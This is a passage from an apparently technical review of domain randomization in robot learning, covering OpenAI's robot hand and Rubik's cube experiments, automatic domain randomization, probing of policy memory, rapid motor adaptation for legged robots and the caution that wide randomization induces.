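| Masses of the block and the parts of the hand | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surface friction | 0.7 to 1.3 times |
| Damping of the joints | 0.3 to 3 times |
| Strength of the motors' response | 0.75 to 1.5 times |
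| Limits of each joint's movement | random shift, typically about 0.15 radians |
| Gravity, in each of three directions | random shift, typically about 0.4 m/s² |

The friction range is narrow compared with the puck's, which ran from 0.1 to 5. Unlike Peng and colleagues, the OpenAI team first calibrated the simulated hand against the real one and centred many of the ranges on the calibrated values. They also added noise to the observations and effects that the physics engine left out: slack in the motors, delays, noise in the movements, tracking markers that briefly froze, and small random pushes on the block.

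### What happened when OpenAI took the randomization away

To test the effect of removing randomizations, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained five policies that differed only in the randomizations used in training. They ran each policy for ten trials on the same robot hand during the same period, interleaving the trials so that wear on the hand would affect every policy alike.

| Training | Mean successes | Median successes |
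|---|---|---|
| All randomizations | 18.8 | 13 |
| No observation noise | 15.1 | 8.5 |
| No physics randomization | 3.5 | 2 |
| No added effects (slack, delays, pushes) | 3.5 | 2 |
| No randomization | 1.1 | 0 |

The policy trained without any randomization reached no targets in six of its ten trials, and its best score was 6. The policy trained with full randomization scored 6 or more in seven of its ten trials. Removing either the physics randomization or the added effects hurt performance almost as much as removing all randomization. Removing observation noise did less harm, probably because the motion-capture cameras were very accurate. When a neural network estimated the block's position from ordinary camera images, a less accurate method, leaving out the noise cut the median score from 11.5 to 3.5.

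The unrandomized policy did learn to turn the block well in simulation, after about 3 years of simulated experience, which took an hour and a half of computing. A policy in the fully randomized simulator needed about 100 years of experience, or 50 hours of computing, to reach the same level. Most of the randomized policy's training therefore went into coping with varied physics.

Ten trials of a single trained network per condition are enough to show that this hand needed randomization, but not to measure the size of the effect precisely, especially when scores under full randomization ran from 1 to 50. The test doesn't measure the effect of task randomization, because all five policies trained on random targets.

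Even the fully randomized policy did much worse on the robot than in simulation, where its median was 50, the maximum. When the researchers locked a wrist joint that often led to drops, the median on the robot rose from 13 to 28.5. An eight-sided prism was harder than the block, with a median of 5. With a ball, the hand managed only a few rotations in a row, and the team suspected that this was partly because they hadn't randomized any of the settings that govern rolling. Still, the result surprised Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, who said in MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube* that she was "kind of amazed" and wouldn't have expected it to work.

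### Removing the memory

Andrychowicz and colleagues also removed the policy's memory while keeping all the randomizations. The recurrent policy had a median of 13 successes on the robot. Two policies without memory had medians of 3.5 and 3, and often got stuck and ran out of time. These two differed only in whether a second network, which estimates future reward during training, kept its memory.

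The team collected these numbers at different times, on a machine that kept breaking and changing, so they are less decisive than they look. In 2019 the team reran the same recurrent policy on a modified version of the hand, and its mean fell from 18.8 to 4.0, below the 4.7 that the better memoryless policy had averaged the year before. Changes to the robot can therefore produce a difference as large as the one attributed to memory.

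The simulated results are more convincing. The recurrent policy outperformed the memoryless ones with full randomization, but without randomization they all reached the same performance in the same time. Memory helped only when there were hidden parameters to infer, as the theory predicts. The researchers could also tell from the recurrent policy's memory, four times out of five, whether the block was larger or smaller than average.

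A policy has good reason to learn about the block in this task, because an episode can contain 50 targets with the same block and friction, and anything learned during the first turn can help with the other 49. In the grip example, longer episodes made a test worthwhile even when slippery or rough objects were rare. But a block-turning policy may not need a separate test, because every ordinary turn already shows how the block responds.

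The random targets also create a small incentive for the policy to keep its options open, because it doesn't receive the next target until it reaches the current one. A firm grip from which the block can turn in any direction is more useful than one that suits only the current target. The penalty for drops also rewards a firm grip, so the success counts can't show which incentive shaped the policy.

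### How automatic domain randomization works

Hand-set ranges had taken months of tuning on the robot. Ranges that are too narrow leave out the real hand, and ranges that are too wide make training slow or impossible. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, replaced the manual tuning with automatic domain randomization, or ADR, which widens each range when the policy is ready for it. The procedure runs as follows:

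1. Training starts with a single simulator, whose settings come from measurements of the real hand. Every range has zero width.
2. Half of the time, a worker computer runs a boundary episode. It draws all the settings from their current ranges, then picks one setting at random and moves it to the top or the bottom of its range.
3. The worker counts how many targets the policy reaches and stores the count with the other results for that boundary.
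4. When a boundary has 240 results, the algorithm averages them. If the average is at least 20 successes, the boundary moves outward by one step. If it is 10 or fewer, the boundary moves back by one step. In between, it stays where it is. The algorithm then clears the results and starts collecting again.
5. The other half of the time, workers run ordinary episodes with every setting drawn from inside its range. The policy trains on both types of episode.

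Testing at the boundary shows whether the policy can handle the most extreme value of one setting while the others vary as usual. Each step is 0.02 in the algorithm's internal units, and its physical size depends on the setting. The simulator multiplies the calibrated sliding friction of the Rubik's cube by $e^{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the internal value, so one step raises the upper limit by about 2%. The multiplier for the cube's size is $e^{0.15\lambda}$, so the same step raises the upper limit on size by only 0.3%. Raising the friction limit to one and a half times the calibrated value takes about 20 steps, which requires at least 4,800 boundary episodes for that limit alone.

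Akkaya and colleagues measure the overall width of the ranges by *ADR entropy*:

$$\mathcal{H}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\left(\phi_i^{H}-\phi_i^{L}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the number of randomized parameters, and $\phi_i^{H}$ and $\phi_i^{L}$ are the upper and lower limits of parameter $i$. The entropy is the average logarithm of the range widths, in nats per parameter. A range one unit wide contributes zero, and a narrower one contributes a negative number. If entropy goes up by 0.1, the typical range has become about 10% wider. The entropy can be high even when a few parameters still have narrow ranges.

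By the end of one block-turning run, the randomization ranges were much wider than the hand-set ranges of 2018. The block's size varied by about 16% in either direction instead of 5%, and its mass ranged from about 0.3 to 2.3 times the average instead of 0.5 to 1.5. Gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s², although it is about 9.8 for any real hand.

The gravity range shows how ADR changes what the training distribution represents. Muratore and colleagues suggested reading that distribution as the engineer's uncertainty about the real robot. Under ADR, it reflects what the policy has learned to handle, so it can include a gravity of 6 even if nobody believes that value is possible. The best policy for such a distribution may hedge against conditions that its designers know to be impossible. This might reduce performance on the real robot, but it might also help if strange gravity resembles a real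 effect that the simulator lacks.

ADR can widen only the settings that the simulator has. To imitate everything else, Akkaya and colleagues added a small neural network that interfered with the policy's movements and pushed on the object. The network's weights were drawn at random for each episode, and ADR controlled how strong the interference was. They had also tried training an opponent to make the policy fail, which is close to the worst-case objective described earlier, but the random networks gave better transfer between simulators. They think that variety helps more than a strong opponent does.

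### Wider ranges on the block

Akkaya and colleagues compared ADR to hand-set ranges on the block-turning task. Each policy got 10 trials on the robot and 500 in a simulator with the hand-set ranges. The "Small", "Medium" and "Large" policies are snapshots from successive points in a single ADR training run. "XL" and "XXL" come from longer runs at a larger scale.

| Policy | Training | ADR entropy | Mean, simulation | Mean, robot | Median, robot |
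|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, as first reported | – | – | 43.4 | 18.8 | 13 |
| 2018 policy, run again in 2019 | – | – | 33.8 | 4.0 | 2 |
| Hand-set ranges, new training | 13.8 days | at most −0.348 | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| ADR Small | 0.6 days | −0.881 | 21.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| ADR Medium | 4.4 days | −0.135 | 34.4 | 3.2 | 2 |
| ADR Large | 13.8 days | 0.126 | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| ADR XL | longer, larger scale | 0.305 | 45.0 | 16.0 | 12.5 |
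| ADR XXL | longer, larger scale | 0.393 | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

The cleanest comparison is between the new policy with hand-set ranges (2.7 successes) and ADR Large (13.3). They had the same network, training settings and amount of training, but the typical ADR range was at least 1.6 times as wide. In five of its ten trials, ADR Large beat the hand-set policy's best score of 11. The simulation scores did not predict this, as the hand-set policy scored slightly higher in simulation on the distribution it had trained on.

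The differences in the table can't all be attributed to the width of the ranges. The Large policy had wider ranges than Small, but it also trained for longer. The XL and XXL policies had more computing power as well as wider ranges, so the 32.0 reflects all of these advantages. ADR Large's ranges were wider than the hand-set policy's, and they also grew gradually.

Akkaya and colleagues tried to separate the effect of wide ranges from the effect of widening them gradually. They trained new policies from scratch on fixed ranges copied from the Small, Medium, Large and XL stages, and compared them with a normal ADR run, training every policy for the same amount of time. The ADR run learned much faster, and among the fixed-range policies, those with wider ranges learned more slowly. The researchers suspect that with a hard enough task and wide enough ranges, training from scratch would never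 succeed, because the policy would hardly ever earn a reward to learn from.

This comparison, made only in simulation, shows that a gradual start speeds up learning. It is still unknown whether a policy that eventually mastered the wide fixed ranges would do as well on the real hand.

The 2018 policy's ten-trial average fell from 18.8 to 4.0 in the year between the two studies. In that time OpenAI had extended the rubber on the fingertips, moved cables inside the fingers, altered a pulley in the wrist and retuned the motors' force limits. The researchers presume that changes of this kind caused the drop. The hand was the same model in the same laboratory, so the 2018 ranges covered that particular hand better than they covered modest changes to it. Every average in the table therefore depends on the state of the robot at the time as well as on the policy. The retrained policy with hand-set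 ranges did no better than the old one, which supports OpenAI's view that someone would have had to retune those ranges for the changed hand.

Removing randomization had its starkest effect on the network that estimated the cube's position from camera images. When the network was trained without randomized images, its orientation error in simulation was 4 degrees, compared with 6.5 degrees for the randomized version. On real images, its average error was 129 degrees, about what random guessing would give, while the randomized version's was less than 8 degrees. Widening the range of image randomization with ADR brought much smaller gains. For the block, the orientation error on real images fell from 5.2 to 5.1 degrees and the position error from 8.5 to 7.9 mm.

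### The Rubik's cube

OpenAI then used ADR on a much harder object, a Rubik's cube. The cube has 26 visible pieces that jam if one face is slightly out of line when another turns. The simulated cube had 66 degrees of freedom, and the team calibrated it only roughly.

Existing software, the Kociemba solver, worked out which faces to turn. The policy carried out those instructions one at a time, either turning the top face a quarter-turn or flipping the cube to bring another face to the top. In tests, the hand had to scramble a solved cube, which is as difficult as solving a scrambled one, and the operators didn't have to set up a scrambled cube correctly for every trial. All trials used the same randomly chosen sequence of 26 turns and 17 flips. Completing 22 of these 43 steps counted as half a scramble. A trial ended when the hand dropped the cube, spent 128 seconds on one step, or completed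 50 steps.

| Policy | How the robot sensed the faces | ADR entropy | Mean steps | Half scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranges | sensors in the cube | at most −0.569 | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR | sensors in the cube | −0.084 | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR XL | sensors in the cube | 0.467 | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| ADR XXL | sensors in the cube | 0.479 | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| ADR XXL | cameras only | 0.479 | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

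Each percentage comes from ten trials. Two full scrambles in ten trials are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. One of the XXL trials stopped at 42 steps, one short of a full scramble, and another stopped at 21, one short of half.

Only the first two rows compare ADR with hand-set ranges after equal training, and neither policy ever completed half a scramble. The large improvement came with XL and XXL, which the team trained for months while also changing the simulator, the ADR algorithm and the network. Training on the cube used about 13,000 years of simulated experience over that period, compared with about 100 years for the block in 2018. The XXL ranges were only about 1% wider than the XL ranges, which can hardly explain why the mean rose from 17.8 to 26.8. Extra training could explain the rise, and so could luck, since chance often produces a difference this large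 with ten trials per policy.

With cameras alone, the XXL policy completed half a scramble in two trials and never finished one. The same policy ran in both XXL rows, so errors in estimating the face angles caused the drop.

### The argument over the cube claim

Most of the public argument was about the title and the announcement. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about AI, called OpenAI's blog post misleading. According to Design News' *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community*, his main objection was that the hand relied on an algorithm that could already solve the cube. Someone who read only the headline might have thought the robot had learned to solve the puzzle itself.

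Liang and Kurenkov replied to this criticism in Last Week in AI's *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand*, pointing out that both the post and the paper had stated that an existing solver chose the moves. Akkaya and colleagues describe the problem as one of sensing and control. OpenAI also conceded in the post that the robot had not perfected its technique, and Vicki Boykis quoted that line in her newsletter *Normcore Tech*.

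Alex Irpan, who had tried domain randomization in his own robotics work, wrote a more technical critique on his blog in 2019. He didn't mind the solver, because it doesn't make the finger movements any easier, though he thought OpenAI's video would mislead viewers by leaving it out. He objected more to the sensors. The 60% figure came from a cube with electronics inside that reported the angle of each face by Bluetooth, and he couldn't find this mentioned in OpenAI's blog post.

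Irpan's strongest objection is that domain randomization works only if the simulator already contains the effects that matter. Randomizing friction, in his example, will never teach a policy about magnets if the simulator has no magnetism. OpenAI had put a lot of work into making its simulator accurate, although people often describe randomization as a way to get by with a crude one. In 2018 the team fitted 264 parameter values for the hand, and for the cube project they added simulated tendons and pulleys so that the fingers would bend more like the real ones. On a simplified cube, a policy trained in the old simulator averaged 4.8 face turns, and one trained in the improved simulator averaged 14.3. That gain is proportionally as large as many of the gains from wider randomization ranges. Irpan concluded that, when the simulator is good enough, randomization exchanges some of an engineer's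 design time for computing time.

The hand experiments support Irpan on both points. In 2018, the policy trained in a calibrated simulator without randomization usually failed to turn the block even once, so calibration alone was not enough. Randomization alone was not enough either, because scores shifted so much with each change to the real or simulated hand. Irpan incorrectly wrote that ADR never narrows a range. The published algorithm narrows one when the policy does badly at its boundary.

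The solver also limits what the cube results can show about hedging. It had already planned the sequence of moves, so the policy never had to decide what to do with the cube beyond the next turn or flip. Any foresight the hand showed concerned its grip. The results therefore can't show whether wide randomization would lead an agent to plan ahead or gather resources for later goals.

### After OpenAI's hand

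OpenAI later gave up robotics research. According to The Robot Report, Wojciech Zaremba, who had led the hand project, stressed in an interview that AI projects need both computing power and a lot of data.

Researchers continued to widen randomization ranges gradually during training after OpenAI's project ended. Xu and Tran trained their 2026 pendulum controller in much the same way, but a cart that balances one pendulum is far simpler than a five-fingered hand. OpenAI's 2019 scores are a poor guide to what robot hands can do in 2025 and 2026, since they come from ten trials per policy on one laboratory's hardware.

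## Tests of whether robot policies adapt during an episode

Success counts can't show whether a policy changes its behaviour during an episode, so Akkaya and colleagues looked for more direct signs in simulation. They interfered with the Rubik's cube policy partway through its trials and tried to predict facts about the cube from the policy's memory. They were looking for what they called meta-learning, by which they meant implicit adaptation.

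### Interrupting the Rubik's cube policy

In each trial, the simulated hand flipped the cube until it had completed 50 flips or failed. The researchers ran 10,000 trials, timed every flip and recorded where the failures happened. After the 10th and 30th flips, they changed one thing. In some trials they wiped the policy's memory without changing the physics or the cube's position. In others they kept the memory but drew new physics at random, or they disabled a randomly chosen joint of the hand. If the policy was learning about its conditions, the flips should get faster, slow down after each change, and then get faster again.

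As expected, the first flip took longest, and later flips settled at about 4 seconds each, roughly 1.6 seconds less. Trials with only face rotations gave similar results.

Not all of the 1.6 seconds comes from adaptation, however. Every trial starts with the cube in a random position, so a poor grip can also slow the first flip. Wiping the memory helps separate the two effects because it leaves the grip unchanged. The next flip was much slower than the one before the wipe but still much faster than the first flip of the trial, and the hand almost never dropped the cube.

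Wiping the policy's memory erases more than knowledge of the physics. In a recording of one run, the researchers found groups of memory units that were active during particular movements, such as flipping the cube back towards the palm. Some of the slowdown may therefore come from the policy losing track of its current movement.

Randomly changing the physics mid-episode avoids this problem because the policy keeps its memory. The flips slowed down and then recovered, as before. The policy also failed more often than it did after a wipe, and Akkaya and colleagues think it was still making movements that suited the old physics. The physics had stayed constant within each training episode, so training did not reward the policy for detecting a change.

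The policy adapted only partly to a broken joint. When the joint was broken from the start, flips became faster and safer throughout the 50-flip trial, but the hand never did as well as an intact one. When the joint broke after the tenth flip, failures rose sharply and then gradually declined, but the policy never quite did as well as in trials that began with the fault. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the policy's memory may have become fixed on what it learned about the intact hand. Alternatively, the policy may have done worse because it had ten fewer flips to adapt to the fault. Longer trials could help distinguish these explanations, because a ten-flip difference should matter less as trials get longer.

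### Why only complete trials count towards the timing

The flip times include only trials that reached 50 flips, so the averages for the first and fiftieth flips cover the same set of cubes. Without this restriction, the average could fall even if the policy did not adapt. Suppose half of the simulated cubes are easy and take 4 seconds a flip, the other half are hard and take 8, and the policy drops most of the hard ones early. The average flip would take 6 seconds at the start and close to 4 by the end. The drawback is that the 4-second figure describes only conditions in which the policy could complete 50 flips.

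Unlike the flip times, the failure rates have to include the trials that failed. They can therefore fall over a trial simply because trials with hard cubes end early, and they can fall for the same reason after the physics changes or a joint breaks. This makes the recovery in flip times better evidence of adaptation than the recovery in failure rates.

Evidence from the physical hand is anecdotal. The team noticed that the policy seemed more likely to drop the cube early in a trial and after being stuck on a face rotation for several seconds, but they did not count these drops. They guessed that the policy's memory had not yet captured how the cube moves, or had lost that information while the cube sat still. In 2018, Andrychowicz and colleagues had also seen early drops on the real hand and suggested that some of the policy's estimates of its conditions might have been wrong.

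### Predicting the cube's size from the policy's memory

A *readout model* is a small network that researchers train to predict a hidden parameter from a policy's internal state, without changing the policy. In 2018, OpenAI predicted the block's size from the policy's memory after 5 seconds of simulated handling and was right in 80% of cases.

Akkaya and colleagues did this more systematically. They ran a policy in many simulations with different physics and saved the contents of its memory 0.08, 2.4, 4.8 and 9.6 seconds into each episode. They then trained a network with one hidden layer for each of four parameters: the object's size, its mass, the strength of gravity and the length of the simulator's time step. Each network predicted from the saved memory whether its parameter was above or below average, and was tested on new simulations. Accuracy was close to chance at the start of an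 episode but rose within seconds to more than 80% for some parameters. The policy was not explicitly trained to store these values.

The team also compared four block-turning policies from different stages of automatic domain randomization by predicting the block's size from each policy's memory at 4.8 seconds.

| Policy | Training time | ADR entropy | Accuracy of the size prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
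| ADR Small | 0.6 days | −0.881 | 0.68 |
| ADR Medium | 4.4 days | −0.135 | 0.75 |
| ADR Large | 13.8 days | 0.126 | 0.79 |
| ADR XL | longer, larger scale | 0.305 | 0.83 |

Standard errors are between 0.014 and 0.027, so the rise from 0.68 to 0.83 is much too large to be chance, though the last step, from 0.79 to 0.83, could be. Akkaya and colleagues conclude that more varied training leads a policy to infer and store more about its conditions. The results fit that conclusion, but training time rose along with the width of the ranges, and a policy may store more just because it trained longer. Training policies for equal times on narrow and wide ranges would separate the effect of variety from that of training time.

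### Does the policy store only what it needs?

To measure how much information about size the memory contains, the researchers divided the range of sizes, about 17 mm, into eight equal slices and trained a readout model to give a probability for each. If all eight slices are equally likely, the uncertainty is 3 bits. The readout model's uncertainty fell by about 0.9 bits in under 5 seconds and then levelled off near 2 bits, equivalent to four equally likely slices. The model could therefore narrow the size to roughly half the range and no further.

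Akkaya and colleagues interpret the plateau as a sign that their policies store only as much information as they need to act optimally. Remembering the cube's size more exactly would earn no extra reward if it didn't change how the fingers move. But the plateau has other possible causes. The policy's observations are noisy, and handling the cube may never reveal its size more precisely. The readout model is a small network and may have missed information stored in a form it can't decode. It may also read later memories less well, even if they contain more information, because the team trained it on memories from 4.8 seconds into the episode.

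The results for mass support the researchers' interpretation better. Predictions of mass from the Rubik's cube policy's memory were only 50% to 60% accurate, barely better than guessing, although the heaviest cube weighed more than four times as much as the lightest. The block-turning policy's memory contained more information about mass. Akkaya and colleagues explain that this policy tosses the block to turn it, so it has to judge its force, while the cube policy flips the cube slowly and deliberately to keep the faces aligned. Extra weight also doesn't make a cube much harder to turn, whereas extra size does.

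Their explanation is plausible, but tossing an object also provides more evidence about its mass than turning it slowly does. The cube policy may have stored little about mass because the task didn't require it, or because the policy's movements never revealed much. Mikulik and colleagues, who studied much smaller problems, suspected that their agents stored more information than they needed.

A readout model also can't show that the policy uses what it stores. A large cube holds the fingers further apart, so any memory that tracks the fingers will contain a clue to the cube's size, whether or not it affects what the hand does next. One could check by replacing part of the memory with values recorded while the hand held a bigger cube and seeing whether the fingers open wider. The wipe and the new physics come closer to this test because both changed how the hand behaved, but neither shows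 which stored information caused the change.

### Passive inference and test actions

A policy can get information about its conditions by taking a test action or by learning about hidden parameters as a by-product of doing the task (*passive inference*). Andrychowicz and colleagues gave their policy a memory for passive inference. They expected the first moments of handling to reveal, for example, the object's weight or how fast the index finger could move.

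The perturbation tests and readout models can detect inference, but they can't show whether a policy acts deliberately to gather information. A policy that always made the most direct flip and one that first squeezed the cube to measure it would both get faster as their memory filled, slow down after a memory wipe, and hold a rough estimate of the cube's size. The slow first flip could include some testing, but it could equally come from a poor grip or careful handling.

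A better test would compare the ordinary policy with one that receives the true physics as an input. In the grip example, a robot that knew the surface would not touch the object before gripping it, so a touch beforehand shows that the robot is testing the surface. If the ordinary hand policy made a movement at the start of a trial that the informed policy left out, and that movement made the object's size easier to predict from the policy's memory, it would probably be a test action. Akkaya and colleagues report no such comparison.

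As with the block, the hand would gain little from separate tests, because ordinary handling already provides evidence. Within 5 seconds, about as long as the first flip takes, the memory held most of the information about size that the readout model could recover.

### A walking robot trained to infer its conditions

A walking robot also gets information about the ground with every step. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) used this information in a method called rapid motor adaptation. They trained the policy in two phases, both in simulation, and tested it on the A1, a four-legged robot weighing about 12 kg.

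1. A network compresses 17 facts about the conditions, including the load, the friction and the strength of each motor, into a code of eight numbers. A walking policy receives this code along with the state of the robot. Reinforcement learning trains the two networks together.
2. The true conditions are unavailable on a real robot, so a separate adaptation module learns to estimate the code from the last half second of movement. It learns by supervised learning, which means that it compares each estimate with the correct code from the simulator and reduces the error.

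On the robot, the module updates its estimate 10 times a second, while the walking policy issues 100 commands a second. The team trained the module on walks that relied on its own imperfect estimates, because smooth walks alone would not have prepared it for stumbles. Yu and colleagues retrained their predictor on its own mistakes for the same reason.

This design makes the inference passive. The walking policy always had the correct code during training, so it gained nothing by acting to gather information. In the second phase, only the module changed, and it was trained to make accurate estimates, not to produce informative movements. Any success of the method therefore shows how much a robot can learn without acting to gather information.

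Kumar and colleagues compared the method with several alternatives in simulation, averaging results over three trained policies with 1,000 episodes each. The randomization ranges were slightly wider than in training, and the physics changed about once a second.

| Policy | Information about the conditions | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Walking policy with the true code | exact | 76.2% |
| Rapid motor adaptation | code estimated from the last half second | 73.5% |
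| Randomized training only | none | 62.4% |
| Explicit system identification | estimates of the physical values themselves | 56.5% |
| Rapid motor adaptation, module switched off | none | 52.1% |
| Code fitted to recorded walks | 40,000 samples from the new conditions | 41.7% |

Passive inference brought the success rate to within 3 percentage points of that of a policy with perfect information. Test actions could therefore have added very little in these conditions, even if they had no drawbacks.

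Estimating the physical values directly worked worse than having no information. Kumar and colleagues point out that different conditions can have identical effects on a robot's movement, which makes it impossible to work out each value separately. The eight-number code avoids this problem because it has to capture only how the robot should change its walk. Akkaya and colleagues similarly suggested that their policies kept only useful information, but Kumar and colleagues built the compression into their design.

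The team also tracked the module's estimates as the real robot, its feet wrapped in plastic, walked across an oiled plastic sheet. In the trial they analysed, the robot started slipping after about 2 seconds, and two of the eight numbers in the code shifted. The robot regained roughly its original rhythm while pushing harder with its knees, and the two numbers stayed at their new values while the ground was slippery. It crossed the oily patch in 90% of runs. When carrying more than 8 kg on its back, the robot without the module rarely fell but stopped moving forward, while the full system carried up to 12 kg.

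A walking policy trained only on correct codes may do badly with estimated ones. In *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots*, Kumar, Li and colleagues (2022) dealt with this for two-legged robots, which fall more easily, by training the walking policy further on the module's estimates. That extra training could in principle reward test actions, because a movement that improves the estimate can lead to better walking afterwards. A recurrent policy like OpenAI's has the same incentive throughout its training.

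### Robots trained to run tests

In some tasks, a robot gets useful evidence only after it is too late to act on it. In the simulated task Striker, a robot arm hits an object once and tries to make it stop at a target. How far the object slides reveals its mass and the resistance to its motion, but by then the arm has already struck. *Environment Probing Interaction Policies* (Zhou, Pinto and Gupta, 2019) examines whether a robot does better with a separate policy that only runs tests, using Striker and Hopper, a task in which a one-legged robot has to hop forward as fast as possible.

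The testing policy acts for 10 steps, and a network summarizes what happened as a short list of numbers. The simulation then resets, and a second policy, which receives that summary, does the task. What makes the first policy run good tests is its reward:

$$R=\text{prediction error without the summary}-\text{prediction error with the summary}$$

Both errors measure how well a model predicts the next state of the simulation when the robot does the task. A movement earns a high reward if its result helps predict what will happen later. Zhou and colleagues distinguish this from curiosity rewards, which encourage an agent to seek whatever it predicts badly.

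Every policy was tested on hidden parameter values that were not used in its training. Hopper had eight hidden parameters and Striker had two.

| Policy | Source of information | Hopper: reward | Striker: distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless, randomized training | none | 1,025 | 0.297 m |
| Recurrent | its own attempt at the task | 917 | 0.418 m |
| Last 10 states and actions | its own attempt at the task | 1,143 | 0.259 m |
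| Random movements first | 10 random steps | 1,101 | 0.410 m |
| Tests rewarded by task success | 10 chosen steps | 1,057 | 0.458 m |
| Tests rewarded by better prediction | 10 chosen steps | 1,303 | 0.162 m |
| True parameters as an input | exact | 1,474 | 0.133 m |

Trained tests closed about 60% of the gap between the memoryless policy and perfect information in Hopper, and about 80% in Striker. The Striker result is clearer, because in Hopper the testing policy's scores varied by 173 points between training runs, more than its lead over the policy with a short history. Theory would also predict a larger benefit in Striker, since an arm that strikes once can't learn much by doing the task.

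The "task success" row is the most relevant to whether varied training leads to testing. Those policies also had 10 steps to act before the task began, but their reward depended only on how well the task went afterwards, as in ordinary training. They did worse than the policy with a short history in both tasks. Zhou and colleagues blame the difficulty of assigning credit, because a good result on the task does not mean that the test before it was useful. Training on task reward may therefore fail to produce a test that would help in theory. The recurrent policy also did badly, but its memory had only 32 units, compared with 1,024 in OpenAI's Rubik's cube policy, so its failure is weak evidence about larger networks.

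The reset makes these tests unrealistically easy, because the robot gets 10 steps that don't count toward the task and then starts as though nothing had happened. When Zhou and colleagues removed the reset, so that the task began wherever the test had left the robot, the Hopper score fell from 1,303 to 1,193, which was still higher than every alternative without the true parameters. In Striker, the testing policy lost its advantage and did about as well as the memoryless one. All of these experiments were in simulation, where a failed test can't damage anything.

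On real hardware, it can be hard to tell whether a robot is acting to gather information or making a clumsy but effective attempt at the task. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Industrial Insertion Tasks*, Schoettler, Nair and colleagues (2020) trained a robot arm in simulation to push a block into a hole whose position varied by up to 5 mm in each direction. The policy used the results of earlier trials to adjust its next attempt, so it adapted between trials but not within them. On new simulated tasks, it succeeded about 20% of the time at first and solved each task within 20 trials. The real arm also learned to plug in an electrical connector and fit a gear onto a shaft in fewer than 20 trials each, even when the researchers gave it a target that was 2 or 3 mm off.

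Schoettler and colleagues believe that the main thing the arm carried over from simulation was "structured exploration noise", random variation in its movements that covers the places where the hole might be. When they removed the variation by always choosing the most likely movement, success fell from 100% to 44% on the connector with a 3 mm error, and from 100% to 84% on the gear with a 2 mm error. Without the variation, the part often got stuck on the edge of the hole instead of wobbling around the point of contact until it slid in. The wobbling counts as a test action only if the policy uses the information it gains from it. Here, like jiggling a key, it mostly seems to have worked the part into place directly.

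The range of randomization also affected whether the arm could learn from its attempts. When the simulated hole varied too much, sometimes every real attempt failed. The reward only registered success, so in those cases the policy had no information about where the hole was.

### Choosing informative movements before training

Engineers can also design the tests, as part of system identification. When they fit a simulator to a robot's recorded movements, errors in one setting can cancel errors in another. Suppose an arm pushes a puck with a force of 0.4 newtons. A 0.2 kg puck with a friction coefficient of 0.1 accelerates at about 1 m/s², and so does a 0.1 kg puck with a friction coefficient of 0.3, so engineers can't tell them apart from a recording of the push. If the arm lets go, however, the first puck slows down at about 1 m/s² and the second at about 3 m/s², so engineers can determine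 the friction by watching the puck coast.

Active system identification chooses movements that separate the possibilities in this way. *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (2025) applies this to legged robots. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) addresses errors that cancel out, which can let a simulator match the recorded movements closely even when its individual settings are far from the true ones. In simulated tests on a four-legged robot, a humanoid and a small drone, its method identified the settings more accurately and led to policies that transferred better.

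An optimization that the engineers set up produces these movements before the policy starts its task. They show that informative movements are valuable, but they are not evidence that a policy trained under varied conditions would learn to make them. They also reduce what a policy would gain from learning to make them, because accurate settings allow narrower randomization. The 2026 study also used its method on a real humanoid, the Booster K1, and identified settings that described that robot's movements more accurately.

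## Measurements of how randomization makes robots cautious

Engineers want accurate measurements of their robots partly because policies trained with wide randomization often become *conservative*, meaning they move slowly, crouch, or perform well below what the robot could do. If this caution is hedging, it should decrease when the policy faces less uncertainty.

### What counts as conservative behaviour

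A conservative policy gives up performance in normal conditions, which can be measured in four ways. The robot moves more slowly than it needs to. It keeps a larger margin from failure; for example, a racing car stays farther from the edge of the track. It uses more energy, for example by walking on bent knees. It also tracks commands less accurately, so a humanoid told to walk at 0.8 m/s might reach only 0.6 m/s.

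These numbers mean little without a comparison, because a slow robot may just have weak motors. The natural comparison is a policy with the same robot, reward and network but narrower ranges. If $\mu_0$ stands for normal conditions, the price of the wider ranges is

$$V_{\mu_0}^{\text{narrow}}-V_{\mu_0}^{\text{wide}}$$

Both policies should also run in unusual conditions, to show what protection the price buys.

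Measuring the effect of randomization requires keeping the reward the same, because most walking rewards penalize energy use or jerky movement, and a heavy penalty slows a robot down in any simulator. Errors in the simulator can slow it down too. In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) rewarded Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, for running fast, with a slight penalty for energy use. In a standard simulator it learned a slow walk, and the team suspected that the default motor model damped the legs too heavily. With a more accurate motor model and realistic signal delays, it learned to gallop, reaching 1.34 m/s in simulation and 1.18 m/s on the physical robot.

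### Early measurements on four-legged robots

Tan and colleagues also measured the trade-off directly, though their results are now mainly of historical interest because their networks had no memory and could not adapt to the physics. During training, the simulator applied random pushes and drew ten physical settings for each episode, including the robot's mass (within 20% of the default), its inertia (within 50%) and the sensor delay (0 to 40 ms). The researchers then tested the controllers in simulation, varying one setting at a time across ten evenly spaced values and keeping the others at their defaults.

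The controller trained without randomization did best near the default inertia, but its score could drop sharply when the inertia changed. The randomized controller scored about the same at every value, but its best score was lower. Across all the tests, the randomized controllers' scores varied less and were lower on average.

Randomized training maximizes average performance over episodes in which everything varies at once. These tests changed only one setting at a time, so they stayed close to normal conditions, where a specialist has the advantage. The lower average therefore doesn't show that training failed to find a good compromise. Randomization helped on the real robot. In the best group, which also had a reduced set of sensor inputs, the robot trotted more than three metres and stayed upright for the full six seconds in all nine runs.

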